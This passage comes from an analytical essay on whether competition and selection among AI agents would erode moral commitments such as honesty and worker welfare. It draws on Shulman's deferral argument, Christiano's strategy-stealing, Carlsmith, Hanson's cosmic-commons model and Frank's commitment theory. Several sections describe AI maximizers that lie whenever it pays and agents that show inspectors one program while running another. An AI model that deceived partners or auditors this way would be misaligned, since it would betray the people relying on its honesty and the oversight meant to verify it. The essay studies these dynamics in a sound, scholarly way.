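These arguments concern how AI agents would treat humans, and they don't show that the agents would lose every moral commitment. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity could emerge within a community of AIs. The honest accounting firm might therefore stay honest with other AI-run firms, which can reciprocate, but stop spending on anyone who can't. His argument applies most strongly to commitments to those with nothing to offer in return, which may be the ones humans will most need AI agents to keep.

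### Exact copies and poor copies

There are two opposite objections to the second premise. Agents might copy themselves so exactly that there is no variation for selection to act on, or so inaccurately that no trait lasts.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, rejected the idea that limited resources and competing replicators are enough for evolution. The Price equation also requires variation. If engineers encrypt a tiny machine's building instructions so that a single error scrambles them completely, all working copies are practically identical, and selection has almost no effect. Companies do vary, but a subsidiary inherits little of its parent's character, because much of it comes from senior executives, who cannot be duplicated. If the resemblance fades after four generations, the effects of selection cannot build up over more than four.

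The objection about companies is much weaker when AI systems run them. A company can copy an AI executive exactly, so the dishonest accounting firm could put copies of its managing AI in charge of a hundred subsidiaries.

Exact copying is a more serious obstacle, but it only stops new types from arising. A reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that a very rare type of space coloniser, present from the start, could still come to dominate the frontier. A theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher makes this precise. In the version that Harris derives, average fitness ⟨f⟩ changes from one generation to the next by

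⟨f(t + 1)⟩ − ⟨f(t)⟩ = Var(f)/⟨f(t)⟩

when there is no mutation. The variance is never negative, so average fitness keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remain. Yudkowsky was mainly asking how evolution could build complex new adaptations, which takes many rounds of mutation and selection. Eliminating a moral commitment requires no new adaptation if some agents never had the commitment in the first place.

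Perfect copying therefore defeats the argument only if the founding population contains no pure maximizers and nothing later turns an agent into one. Hendrycks describes such a beginning in a story he considers far too optimistic. A single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a price that discourages others from developing their own, so its researchers' intentions shape most of the world's AI agents. Even then, Bostrom would expect a maximizer to appear occasionally, for instance from a new combination of modules, unless society banned almost all change.

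Very poor copying raises a different difficulty. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors, which may have little in common with their designers. He represents the possible designs as a branching tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier program. Fitness need not rise in this model, and if each program designs only one successor that is worse than itself, fitness falls forever because there are no alternatives to select from. Long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants do, so a fast-growing maximizer that designs bad successors can lose to a slower moral agent that designs good ones.

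The case for selection is stronger if agents can also copy themselves exactly. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, which can be small, of producing a "locked" copy that only ever reproduces itself. AI agents could probably meet the second condition, since software is easy to duplicate. But fitness in the model means the computing power that people choose to allocate, so maximizers won't necessarily win. If people reward honesty and can reliably detect it, an honest lineage may be the fittest. The proof supports the second premise but leaves the third and fourth open.

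### A cost that ends

The argument also assumes that moral agents' commitments handicap them indefinitely. A handicap can shrink towards zero and still eliminate the agents that have it, as with the slow learners in Blume and Easley's markets. In an example from Harris, one lineage always has a fitness of 1, and the other has a fitness of t/(t + 1) in generation t. The second lineage's handicap is a half in the first generation, a third in the second, and only a hundredth in the ninety-ninth, but the lineage's size relative to its rival still falls as 1/t, so its share goes to zero.

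The outcome changes if the handicap shrinks faster. If the two lineages start at equal size and the handicap in generation t is 1/(t + 1)², the second lineage never falls below half the size of its rival. The handicaps then add up to a finite total, as they do for a firm with a fixed welfare budget. A moral agent that keeps finding ways to reduce the handicap its commitments impose can survive if it reduces the handicap quickly enough.

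The handicap could also disappear because competition ends. Yudkowsky points out that selection requires much of the population to die repeatedly and make room for newcomers. Self-replicating machines might consume everything within reach in a few generations, then hardly change until the Sun died. The moral share would then stop falling, as it does in the earlier model once all of the Sun's output is owned and property is secure. The argument that it falls to zero holds only if growth continues or resources keep changing hands.

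Bostrom would answer that such a peace must include everyone. A country that taxes its maximizers to support eudaemonic life may control selection within its borders, but selection continues between countries. Countries that care only about productivity pull ahead, and the eudaemonic country eventually becomes insignificant or repeals its policy. He concludes that only a singleton could prevent this. His conclusion depends on whether economic leadership lets a country take what others have. A well-defended country might fall far behind economically and still keep its territory and way of life.

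### Giving up early

Even if competition would take centuries to ruin moral agents, they may abandon their commitments sooner. Bostrom suggests that powers which expect to lose because of their eudaemonic activities may scale back those activities before any rival overtakes them. Slow selection therefore gives moral commitments less protection, because agents can drop them as soon as they foresee losing.

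Suppose the honest accounting firm calculates that in thirty years its rival will be rich enough to outbid it for every new processor. Its managing AI may cancel the welfare budget now, while the two firms are still nearly equal, because the same savings would do less to close the gap later. Outside investors who expect the firm to decline may add to the pressure by demanding a higher return, which makes its commitment more expensive long before the rival has won anything. Agents may also abandon honesty because they wrongly believe it is a losing strategy.

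Foresight can also lead an agent to keep its commitments. If the firm values its workers' welfare in each year for its own sake, and expects to close in thirty years whatever it does, it has good reason to spend on them while it can. Cutting back makes sense if the firm expects this to save it, and either values its survival above its workers' welfare or plans to do more for them later. If it values survival more, its commitment was weaker than it seemed. If it plans to do more later, it may still hold its values and only have postponed acting on them, although its present workers are worse off for the delay.

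## The reply that moral agents can compete now and spend later

An agent that postpones acting on its values can reinvest everything it earns, so it has no handicap while it waits. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman defended this strategy, called deferral, with the example of a race to settle the universe. Two advanced civilisations start near each other, at about the same time, in otherwise empty space. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible.

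Shulman expects the Eudaimonians and the Locusts to split the universe almost evenly, with little waste. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within their range, and only then turn their resources to producing welfare. An even split without waste could be half as good as a universe held by the Eudaimonians alone. If the Locusts were instead bound to take almost everything, moral agents could do little about it.

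### What it costs to carry values through space

Shulman expects both sides to send von Neumann probes, machines that land in a star system, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies onwards. Each probe needs an AI system, star maps and a huge technical library, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to produce welfare one day would add perhaps a billionth to the data. It wouldn't have to define welfare, since it could be an instruction to obey orders that will arrive from behind the frontier. The rest of the probe could weigh far more than its data storage, so Shulman guesses that the instruction might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorites, supernovae and the uneven spacing of stars would make a much bigger difference.

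Even this penalty would be decisive if the distance were unlimited. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, and probes can only ever reach those within a few billion light-years, so the faster side has limited room to surround the slower one.

How much room it needs depends on where the two sides start. Suppose they start 10 light-years apart, can travel ten billion light-years in every direction, and keep whatever they reach first. By the author's arithmetic, which ignores luck and the expansion of space, the Eudaimonians end up with these shares:

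| Speed penalty | Eudaimonian share |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 49.96% |
| One part in ten billion | 46% |
| One part in a billion | 12.5% |
| One part in a hundred million | 0.01% |

Shulman's conclusion holds comfortably if his guess is right, but if the true penalty is a thousand times larger, the Eudaimonians lose three quarters of their share. A handicap in speed can be far worse than a handicap in growth. Moral agents that grow 1 per cent more slowly still have 42 per cent of resources after 44 doublings, but if they travelled 1 per cent more slowly, nearby Locusts would confine them to a sphere about 1,000 light-years across. A more distant rival is less dangerous. If the two sides started a billion light-years apart, the same 1 per cent speed penalty would leave the Eudaimonians with about 46 per cent.

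### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) about any contest for long-term influence. He assumes that whatever strategy an AI with alien aims might use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources can use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that the group can decide later what to do with it.

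The name "strategy-stealing" comes from combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening mark, then pretend to be the second player and follow the same strategy. An extra mark never hurts in this game, so the first player would always win. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works only because the players have the same aim and the same moves available, and a spare move does no harm. Contests between AI agents meet these conditions roughly at best, so Christiano's version is an assumption, not a theorem.

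The symmetry also holds when agents start with unequal resources. In an argument from 2017 that Christiano quotes, the majority divides into groups that are each as large as the rival. If a maximizer holds 1 per cent of all resources, moral agents with the other 99 per cent can form 99 groups that each do what the maximizer does. No group has an advantage over any other, so each can expect to finish with about 1 per cent.

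Christiano allows that people can't copy a rival AI if they don't know how to make their own AI systems pursue human aims. Nor can they fully match it if they care about the present as well as the distant future, because they will spend some of what a single-minded rival invests. Christiano thinks this spending may give the rival a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. For example, if moral agents with half of all resources spend half their wealth at the start and reinvest everything afterwards, their share drops to a third and then stays there. In the discussion below his post, he added that people might also hand their resources to an AI with bad aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

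The programmer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value. He also saw a conflict between safety and competitiveness. People want AI systems that respect their wishes and accept correction, but such systems would also defer to their mistakes, which rivals could exploit. Some strategies may also be too subtle for people to understand, let alone copy. Christiano answered that he meant broad instructions, such as acquiring flexible influence on the user's behalf, rather than narrow ones, such as starting a car company. This helps only if the AI is a better judge than the user of what will serve the user, and the user still remains in control.

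### Which commitments can wait

A moral agent can postpone spending money on art or future people, but if it refuses to lie, it has to do so while it is competing. It also has to protect the welfare of the minds that do the competing during that time, because they have to live through the delay.

Most moral agents will have commitments of both kinds. Take an agent whose commitments would give it a handicap of 10 per cent if it acted on all of them now. If moral agents like this and pure maximizers start with equal shares, and the maximizers double their resources 44 times, the result depends on how much of the 10 per cent can wait:

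| Part of the handicap that cannot wait | Final moral share |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 percentage point | 42% |
| 2 percentage points | 35% |
| 5 percentage points | 18% |
| All 10 percentage points | 4.5% |

An agent may therefore care about many things and lose almost nothing, if it is willing to postpone acting on nearly all of them. A generous agent with few scruples could keep a larger share than a frugal one with a strict code of conduct.

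One of Shulman's readers worried that the probes might be sentient. If every failed probe that ran out of energy felt something like death by starvation, the race might produce more misery than the Eudaimonians could later make up for. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. So even if their control programs had the worst possible experiences, he argued, later happy lives would far outweigh that suffering. The reader conceded that he had probably been too pessimistic.

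The accounting firm's case is harder, because its business consists almost entirely of digital minds at work. If their number grows by 5 per cent a year, the author calculates that the worker-years over the whole wait, however long, add up to at most 20 years of work by the final workforce. Someone who simply adds up welfare could accept this, because 20 years of good lives for a workforce of that size would offset all the equally bad years before, and everything after that would be a gain. But many people think it wrong to make some minds suffer so that others can flourish later. They would count the workers' welfare, like honesty, as a commitment that an agent must keep even while it is competing.

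### When a moral agent cannot copy its rival

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith lists seven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption might fail. Only some of them favour bad values in general.

Two of the seven hurt any agent with a definite goal, good or bad. A pure maximizer that burns galaxies for speed gets as much of an advantage over a paperclip maximizer as over a moral agent. Agents that don't care what their successors value also have an advantage over both, because both must spend resources to prevent value drift, the gradual change of an agent's aims.

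Bad values have a more general advantage if the most competitive strategy itself involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An agent with good values will hesitate to use such a strategy, because minding these things is a large part of having good values. Nobody knows whether the most competitive strategy is like this. Carlsmith notes that people take comfort from the success of liberal societies, but that record covers only about a hundred years and a small sample of possible political systems.

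Moral constraints, such as refusals to lie, cheat or steal, are a disadvantage against any rival that lacks them, including a benevolent one that lies for the greater good. Constraints therefore don't simply favour bad agents over good ones, and a bad agent might have constraints of its own. Still, an AI with an arbitrary goal has no particular reason to be honest when lying would serve that goal better, whereas a good agent usually has one.

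An agent that protects frail biological humans is in a similar position, because it has something to defend that many rivals lack. But a dictator who insists on remaining human has the same weakness, so the agent is at a disadvantage only against rivals with no vulnerable humans to protect. If the cost of protection doesn't grow with the economy, it amounts to a one-time gift, like the fixed welfare budget in the earlier example. The greater danger may be that rivals threaten those people to extract concessions.

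Persuasion could favor either good or bad values. Carlsmith suggests that some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, but this gives no reason to expect the more persuasive ones to be bad.

Finally, less cautious or reflective agents may win by acting sooner, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. Haste can serve any values, but it probably hurts good ones more than most, since Carlsmith counts adequate reflection on what is good as part of goodness. A commenter on the talk gave the example of a race to launch space probes, where those who stop to think arrive late. Institutions may also hold agents back. According to *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, friendly AI systems controlled by companies, armies or governments might never settle space, even though they could copy a rival that was expanding, because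 the people in charge might not support it or have a mandate for it.

A member of Carlsmith's audience asked whether the strategy-stealing assumption fails in favour of bad values or is just false, with errors that could fall on either side. Destroying resources, for instance, might offend a bad agent's values as much as a good one's. Carlsmith agreed that it was "a little cheat-sy" that he could pick the rival, and he took this as a reason to hope that the dangerous kind of rival may never arise. Shulman had made the related point in 2012 that the first probes would require a huge mobilisation of resources. Few people would support a project to create Locusts, he argued, while probes that sent back information or built something worth having could attract support.

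But Carlsmith still thinks some items on the list, moral constraints and the competitiveness of different political systems, are a worry whatever the rival's exact values. If a good agent has to be ruthless to keep up, it is at a disadvantage against many kinds of rivals.

### Whether values survive the wait

Deferring spending only makes sense if the agent that eventually spends the money wants what the original agent wanted. This problem comes up in an online exchange about whether values and competition will "decouple". The essay that began it gives at least a 30 per cent chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. It accepts that a far-sighted agent could copy a more competitive rival and spend later. But agents will keep designing more capable successors, and a moral agent has to check that each one shares its values. A rival that is happy for any successor of its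 own to hold power can skip most of those checks.

The essay compares this with countries whose colonies broke away. Some of those colonies became extremely influential, as did the reckless countries that founded them. Individuals face the same choice. Some people give money away while young because they fear losing the desire to give, and some deeply religious people avoid learning things that might disturb their faith. Both groups give up wealth or knowledge to protect their values. On this view, selection favours agents with moderately stable values over those that insist on perfect stability.

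A commenter replied that the checks would take a negligible share of an agent's resources. A thousand years after the arrival of superhuman AI, agents might be taking stars apart for energy, while verifying a successor's aims might take a single joule. An agent could use ten times the resources it needed to design a successor, and check everything twice, with almost no effect on its total. A paperclip maximizer would do the same, because it too would want to avoid being replaced by something that only wants to grow. The commenter also expected only a handful of redesigns before values became fixed, which would give selection few opportunities to act.

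The essay questions whether the handicap would stay small. A superintelligence could surely work out how to align a human-sized mind in five minutes, but aligning another superintelligence might remain difficult however clever the designer was. New kinds of AI might keep appearing, each needing new alignment methods. Even if values eventually become fixed, selection could act on them before then for a period that would seem very long to fast-thinking AI systems.

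In the earlier model, the checks are another use of resources that can't be postponed. Suppose designing successors normally takes a thousandth of an agent's resources and careful checking multiplies that by ten. The handicap is then about 0.9 per cent, and moral agents that start with half of all resources still have about 43 per cent after 44 doublings. If design normally takes a hundredth of resources, the handicap is about 9 per cent and they end up with about 6 per cent. The commenter's argument therefore succeeds if design continues to take a very small share of resources, but it doesn't account for delay. Checking may also take time, and a rival that deploys its successor a year earlier gains a year's growth.

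Checks can also fail. If 1 per cent of the waiting agents' resources passes to maximizers during each doubling, the waiting agents' share falls from 50 to about 32 per cent over 44 doublings. If 5 per cent passes each time, their share falls to about 5 per cent, hardly more than the 4.5 per cent they would have kept with a 10 per cent handicap and no drift. Spending now would then be better than waiting, especially if acting on values helps to preserve them.

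There is some reason to think that competing for a long time might change an agent's values. Carlsmith describes a pressure on agents to start valuing for their own sake things that were originally only useful to them. For example, an accounting firm that has done nothing but grow for a century may have promoted the managers who enjoy growth most, and they may see no reason to stop. The probes in Shulman's example can keep their values more easily, because they can copy the same program again and again with error-correcting codes. Firms and AI developers on Earth have to keep changing what they run to compete, so their values are more likely to change.

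### Burning the cosmic commons

Even an agent with perfectly stable values needs something left to spend. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gives an economic model of a race that may leave very little. It treats stars and other places with resources as oases in nearly empty space. A colony grows at an oasis for a while, then launches N seeds towards new oases at a distance x. If A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey, each colony founds N/A new colonies on average. With T as the time between one landing and the next, colonists at the leading edge solve this problem:

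maximise x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1

The ratio x/T is their average speed, and the constraint requires that they at least replace themselves. If they could do more than that and still keep up with the front, some could trade the extra growth for speed and pull ahead. At a stable front, therefore, only one seed from each oasis survives to found a colony, even if the oasis launches a trillion. This makes tougher seeds extremely valuable. If the risk of destruction is constant along the way, a million seeds that penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

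Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate enough, that colonies can act independently, and that the race goes on long enough for selection to work. The colonists need not begin as pure maximizers. Under these conditions, those left at the front are the ones that travel at the highest sustainable speed. Those that fall behind keep the same preferences and hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

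Shulman's Eudaimonians can stay in this race by acting like everyone else while they are at the front, and acting differently only once they have fallen too far behind to affect it. In response, Hanson pointed Shulman to a later paper, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), which has a passage about colonists who stay behind. The paper argues that the mix of colonists' "personalities" depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Another response was that the strategy demands a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it should be easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a human.

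The Eudaimonians may still have to burn resources to keep up. Shulman accepts this as long as burning makes them noticeably faster, because it increases the total they can eventually use. As the reachable universe fills up, extra speed gains them less, and burning the last galaxies would gain them nothing. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so much of what they reach lies far out. If they burned everything in only the first four fifths of their range, they would keep about 49 per cent of what they had reached, by the author's arithmetic. Even with an equal share of territory, they could therefore end up with much less than half of the value that a peaceful settlement would have allowed.

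The resources that the first colonists leave behind may also be worth having. Hanson notes that a slower wave could follow and use resources that the first colonists passed over because they grew too slowly. Patient agents who want long-lasting civilisations might find those resources perfectly adequate. Hanson leaves slower waves out of his main model and says this is perhaps its most serious limitation.

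The model also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a message to Wei Dai, Hanson wrote that policing would be difficult because colonists already travel at the highest speed they can sustain, so the resources needed to catch anyone who gets ahead rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, though he said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

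### Holding what one reaches first

Hanson assumes that an oasis belongs to whoever lands first, and he leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend it. Deferral works only if something close to this assumption is true, because moral agents who must use everything they have on defence can never use it for what they value. Deferral therefore depends on whether war in space favours defenders, so that a small share of an agent's resources can protect a large territory.

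A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the probability of this at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that letting pure maximizers compete freely would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. One reader complained that he gave no reasons for the figure. His reasons were that targets in space are far away and hard to reach in time, so whoever arrives first can use a small fraction of their resources on defence, while an attacker would have to use far more.

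An 80 per cent chance of secure borders means an expected loss of 20 per cent only if maximizers start with almost nothing, because secure borders protect just what an agent has already claimed. If maximizers start as equals and claim half of everything, moral agents can expect 40 per cent of the total, assuming that they lose everything when borders are not secure.

The commenter raised some difficulties himself. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge incoming fire, and defenders who had to do without them would lose a lot of efficiency. Attackers might also be able to set off chain reactions that made stars explode or turned matter into black holes. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. He put the chance that advanced agents could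 cause it at about 40 per cent. He treated it as a separate problem because causing it wins nobody any resources, but conceded that if many uncaring agents had the ability, at least one might have some slight reason to use it.

Defenders have one clear physical advantage, because attackers must carry the fuel they need to slow down. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an analysis that explains why. Attackers can use machinery in their home galaxy to accelerate their ships, but they can't count on similar machinery to stop them at the other end. The launcher must therefore accelerate the braking fuel as well as the ship. If stopping a ship takes nine kilograms of fuel for every kilogram of ship, the launcher must accelerate ten times the ship's mass. The podcaster Robert Wiblin relies on an analysis by Millidge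 to argue that warfare between galaxies strongly favours defenders, and that mature civilisations would probably keep whichever galaxies they settled first.

The first settlers of an empty galaxy also have to brake, so braking alone doesn't explain the advantage. Later arrivals are worse off because they face defenders with a galaxy's worth of industry. A missile that only has to hit its target needs no braking fuel, so destruction takes far fewer resources than conquest. Defenders may therefore be safe from anyone who wants their territory, but not from someone prepared to wreck it or threaten to. One of Wiblin's readers also objected that the argument assumes civilisations that command whole galaxies would have nothing better than today's ideas of ships, lasers, bullets and rockets.

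Surprise could favour attackers. The essay *colder war* points out that defenders in a solar system may not notice ships approaching at a large fraction of light speed until it is too late. The warning time grows with distance. By the essay's arithmetic, a fleet that covers ten light-years at 99 per cent of light speed arrives about 37 days after the light from its launch. If the fleet came at the same speed from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, defenders who saw the launch would have about 25,000 years to prepare. The case for secure borders is therefore much stronger between galaxies than between neighbouring stars.

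The reply is weaker still near Earth. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space between today's states favours the side that seizes and keeps the initiative, and that the best defence is an immediate, coordinated counterattack. A contest between AI agents would begin under similar conditions. Before moral agents could rely on the distances between galaxies for protection, they would have to survive an early period in which rivals might gain a great deal by striking first.

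## The case that moral commitments pay for themselves

An agent can't postpone honesty the way it can postpone charity. But a commitment that sometimes loses money can still be profitable overall, because other agents respond to what they expect the agent to do. The honest accounting firm loses a contract whenever it declines to mislead a customer. But if customers know that it always declines, they may hire it more often, check its work less and stay with it longer. If those gains exceed the cost of the lost contracts, honesty gives the firm an advantage over dishonest competitors.

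### Repeated dealing and reputation

Suppose a customer brings the firm a profit of 10 a year. One lie would earn an extra 50, but the customer would find out and leave. If w is the chance that an honestly treated customer stays for another year, the firm can expect future profits of 10w/(1 − w) from that customer if it stays honest. These profits come to 90 when w is 90 per cent, so lying would lose money, but only 40 when w is 80 per cent, so lying would be profitable. The break-even point is about 83 per cent.

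Reputation makes a lie more damaging to the liar because other customers hear about it and leave too. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) expects both mechanisms to work better among AI agents than among people. AI agents might remember bad behaviour from sixty years ago that people would forget. Agents that expect to live indefinitely also have no known last round in which they could cheat without a later penalty. Millidge argues that competition produces cooperation, since a group that works together can defeat rivals that fight alone. He traces much of human morality to this process. On his account, friendship secures help in hard times, anger leads people to punish cheats, and each generation learns to cooperate through ideas such as duty and honour.

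However, repeated dealing rewards honest behaviour whatever the motive. A pure maximizer will also tell the truth to customers it judges worth keeping, and will lie only to those who are about to leave or would never find out. It therefore collects the same rewards as the honest firm, plus what it gains from those lies. A lasting commitment gives its holder an advantage only if others can recognise it in advance and choose their partners accordingly.

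### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank explained how this could work in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), building on Thomas Schelling's work on threats and promises. For example, a business owner could open a profitable branch in a distant city, but its manager would be able to steal with no risk of detection. If the owner expects every manager to steal, the branch never opens, and honest and dishonest candidates both miss out on a good salary. But if the owner can tell that a candidate would feel too guilty to steal, that candidate can get the job. The manager gives up the chance to steal, but the owner would not have opened the branch for someone willing to take it.

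*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012) summarises the theory that guilt restrains people from cheating when they calculate that they would gain from it, and anger drives them to punish cheats even at a net loss to themselves. Both emotions work because they override calculation. A partner who keeps recalculating the value of loyalty can be trusted only until someone offers a large enough bribe.

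The same mechanism can protect dispositions that nobody would call moral. Frank's book opens with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two American families. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* uses the case to distinguish immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. Revenge may ruin the person who takes it, but fewer enemies are willing to provoke a family known for revenge. Selection for credible commitments can therefore produce vindictive agents as well as honest ones.

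In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) criticise the game theory behind Frank's account and ask how much of the account can survive without it. They liken Frank's account to the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", a disposition to cooperate with others who are disposed to do the same. Any such theory has the problem that guilt changes what a person wants. If someone would feel terrible after cheating, cheating isn't their best option, and the commitment has no temptation to overcome. This problem matters for a theory of rational choice but much less for a contest over resources. The dishonest manager would still have made more money from the same branch, so the honest one needs some compensating gain to keep up.

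### Moral employers and their wage bills

Frank applied the idea to companies. Critics complain that managers who spend on social causes are spending other people's money, and that their firms will have higher costs. Frank replies that a socially responsible firm is better at solving commitment problems with employees, customers and other firms. He also argues that many people have acquired a taste for responsible behaviour, and prefer to buy from such firms even when they know their own purchases are too small to affect the outcome. This taste could overcome the free-rider problem that worried Bostrom.

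Workers may share this taste. In *What price the moral high ground?*, Frank collected evidence that people accept lower pay for work they find moral. Cornell undergraduates said they would take a 50 per cent pay cut to write advertisements for the American Cancer Society instead of Camel cigarettes. Public-interest lawyers earn much less than lawyers in private firms. In lawsuits over smoking, expert witnesses who favoured regulation volunteered, while the tobacco industry had to pay its witnesses heavily, even though they were less qualified. *The price of morals*, a study of business economists, found that average pay was higher in industries with low or middling moral satisfaction than in those with high moral satisfaction.

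Students give up nothing by stating a preference in a survey, and moral jobs may differ from other jobs in hours, security or prestige. Even if people accept the lower pay entirely for the sake of a good conscience, this only moves the cost from the employer to the employee. A charity that hires a lawyer for half the usual salary gains an advantage, but the lawyer gives up the other half and has less to invest. If the lawyer and the charity both count as moral agents, their combined resources haven't grown. But when a firm saves money because its honest staff need no supervision, nobody has to pay for that gain.

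The wage discount also depends on workers who have their own money and can turn a job down. An operator who runs copies of an AI system without paying them gets no discount for offering moral work. The operator could still benefit from offering it if the system performed worse on tasks it objected to, but a rival could look for a system without such objections.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a commitment costs a fraction c of an agent's growth, and brings a cooperation gain b whenever a potential partner recognises it, which happens with probability q. The agent then grows at the rate g(1 − c + qb), so the commitment pays for itself if

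qb > c

With a cost of 3 per cent and a gain of 10 per cent, partners must recognise the commitment more than 30 per cent of the time. Below that, the agent has a handicap of c − qb. The following figures, again the author's arithmetic, show what happens over 44 doublings, as in the earlier tables, if moral agents and pure maximizers start with equal shares:

| Chance of recognition | Final moral share |
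|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 100% | 89% |

Good recognition can thus turn a modest handicap into a large advantage. The table assumes that partners never mistake a maximizer for a moral agent. If they make this mistake with probability f, and faking the commitment costs the maximizer m, both sides receive some of the cooperation gain, and the condition becomes

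(q − f)b > c − m

If fakes succeed 20 per cent of the time and cost nothing, the honest firm needs a recognition rate above 50 per cent, rather than 30. If faking costs 1 per cent, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. The honest firm's advantage depends on how much more often partners trust it than its imitator, so reviews that praise everyone do little to reward honesty.

Imitators are also hard to eliminate because partners stop checking when cheats are rare, as in the earlier cycle of trusting, auditing and cheating firms. If checking a partner costs 1 and an undetected cheat costs 20, checking is worthwhile only while more than one partner in 20 is a cheat. Honest and dishonest people also coexist in Frank's own model.

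The gain may also depend on how many moral agents there are. If only agents that value honesty for its own sake reward it, and they hold a share p of all resources, the condition without imitation becomes qbp > c. With the same cost and gain and a recognition rate of 60 per cent, honest firms prosper when moral agents hold more than half of all resources and decline when they hold less, which makes early losses harder to reverse. But a supplier that only wants to avoid fraud will prefer honest customers whatever its own values, so this kind of gain can survive even when moral agents are a small minority.

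### Showing the code

People have to infer character from faces, gossip and past behaviour. AI agents might be able to show each other how they make decisions, which could bring q close to 100 per cent. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the basic case in 2004, under the name "program equilibrium". Two players meet only once. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Ordinarily, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

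In Tennenholtz's version, each player hands the decision to a program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, both earn 3. A player who submits anything else meets a program that cheats, and earns at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so they cooperate even if they have never met, don't expect to meet again and don't care about each other.

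This program is fragile, because a single extra space in the text would make it cheat a trustworthy partner. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), co-written by Yudkowsky, describes programs that instead look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways. One version also checks whether its partner would punish cheating, and cheats partners that would cooperate with anyone. Transparency therefore rewards agents whose cooperation depends on how others behave, but it can hurt agents that cooperate with everyone, because others can see that it is safe to exploit them.

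Real AI agents are harder to read than these short programs. Developers train modern systems instead of writing out their decisions line by line, so a partner could inspect the whole system and still not know what it would do when cheating would benefit it. An agent could also show one program and run another, or have a second agent do what it had promised not to do. Inspection might also expose an agent's trade secrets and weaknesses to a rival. Trusted auditors could solve some of these problems by examining the agent in private and reporting only whether it is honest. They would also need a way to check that nobody altered it afterwards.

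Better inspection would also let pure maximizers compete for the same rewards. If a maximizer can install an irrevocable rule against lying and have an auditor confirm it, it will do so whenever the rule is profitable. Honesty would then survive throughout the economy, even among agents that adopted it only for profit. The honest accounting firm would no longer lose business to a liar, but it would have no advantage over its rival and would still be the only one with a welfare budget.

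Millidge accepts that moral values might disappear in such a world. He thinks many of them exist to prevent deception and betrayal, so agents that could read each other's minds might no longer need them. Rules such as "don't steal" are also shortcuts for people who can't calculate the consequences of every theft. An agent with enough computing power could work out the best moment to betray each partner, though Millidge adds that this moment might never come. Such agents might always cooperate without having anything a moral philosopher would recognise as a value.

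### Replies to Alexander

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander argued that competitors sacrifice whatever doesn't help them win. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019). He goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that most of the predicted disasters are rare or mild. Most people in Malthusian conditions still have lives outside work, foragers never died out completely, and coffee growers don't keep poisoning their customers. He argues that values that keep surviving under such pressure probably don't survive by luck alone.

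The list is good evidence that competition seldom removes human values quickly. It doesn't show that the values' benefits make up for their disadvantages, since law, habit or weak competition could explain many of the same cases. Mowshowitz leaves the explanation to later essays, where he attributes much of the values' survival to slack. He also suggests that people often abandon their values to show others that they have done so, rather than to become more efficient. He admits he hasn't yet justified this claim. If it is true, recognition can work against moral agents, because some groups promote those who prove they have no scruples. The term b in the break-even condition would then be negative for moral agents in such groups.

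Mowshowitz limits his optimism to the present. He concedes that everyday resistance to these pressures will fail against artificial general intelligence or any other extremely strong optimizer.

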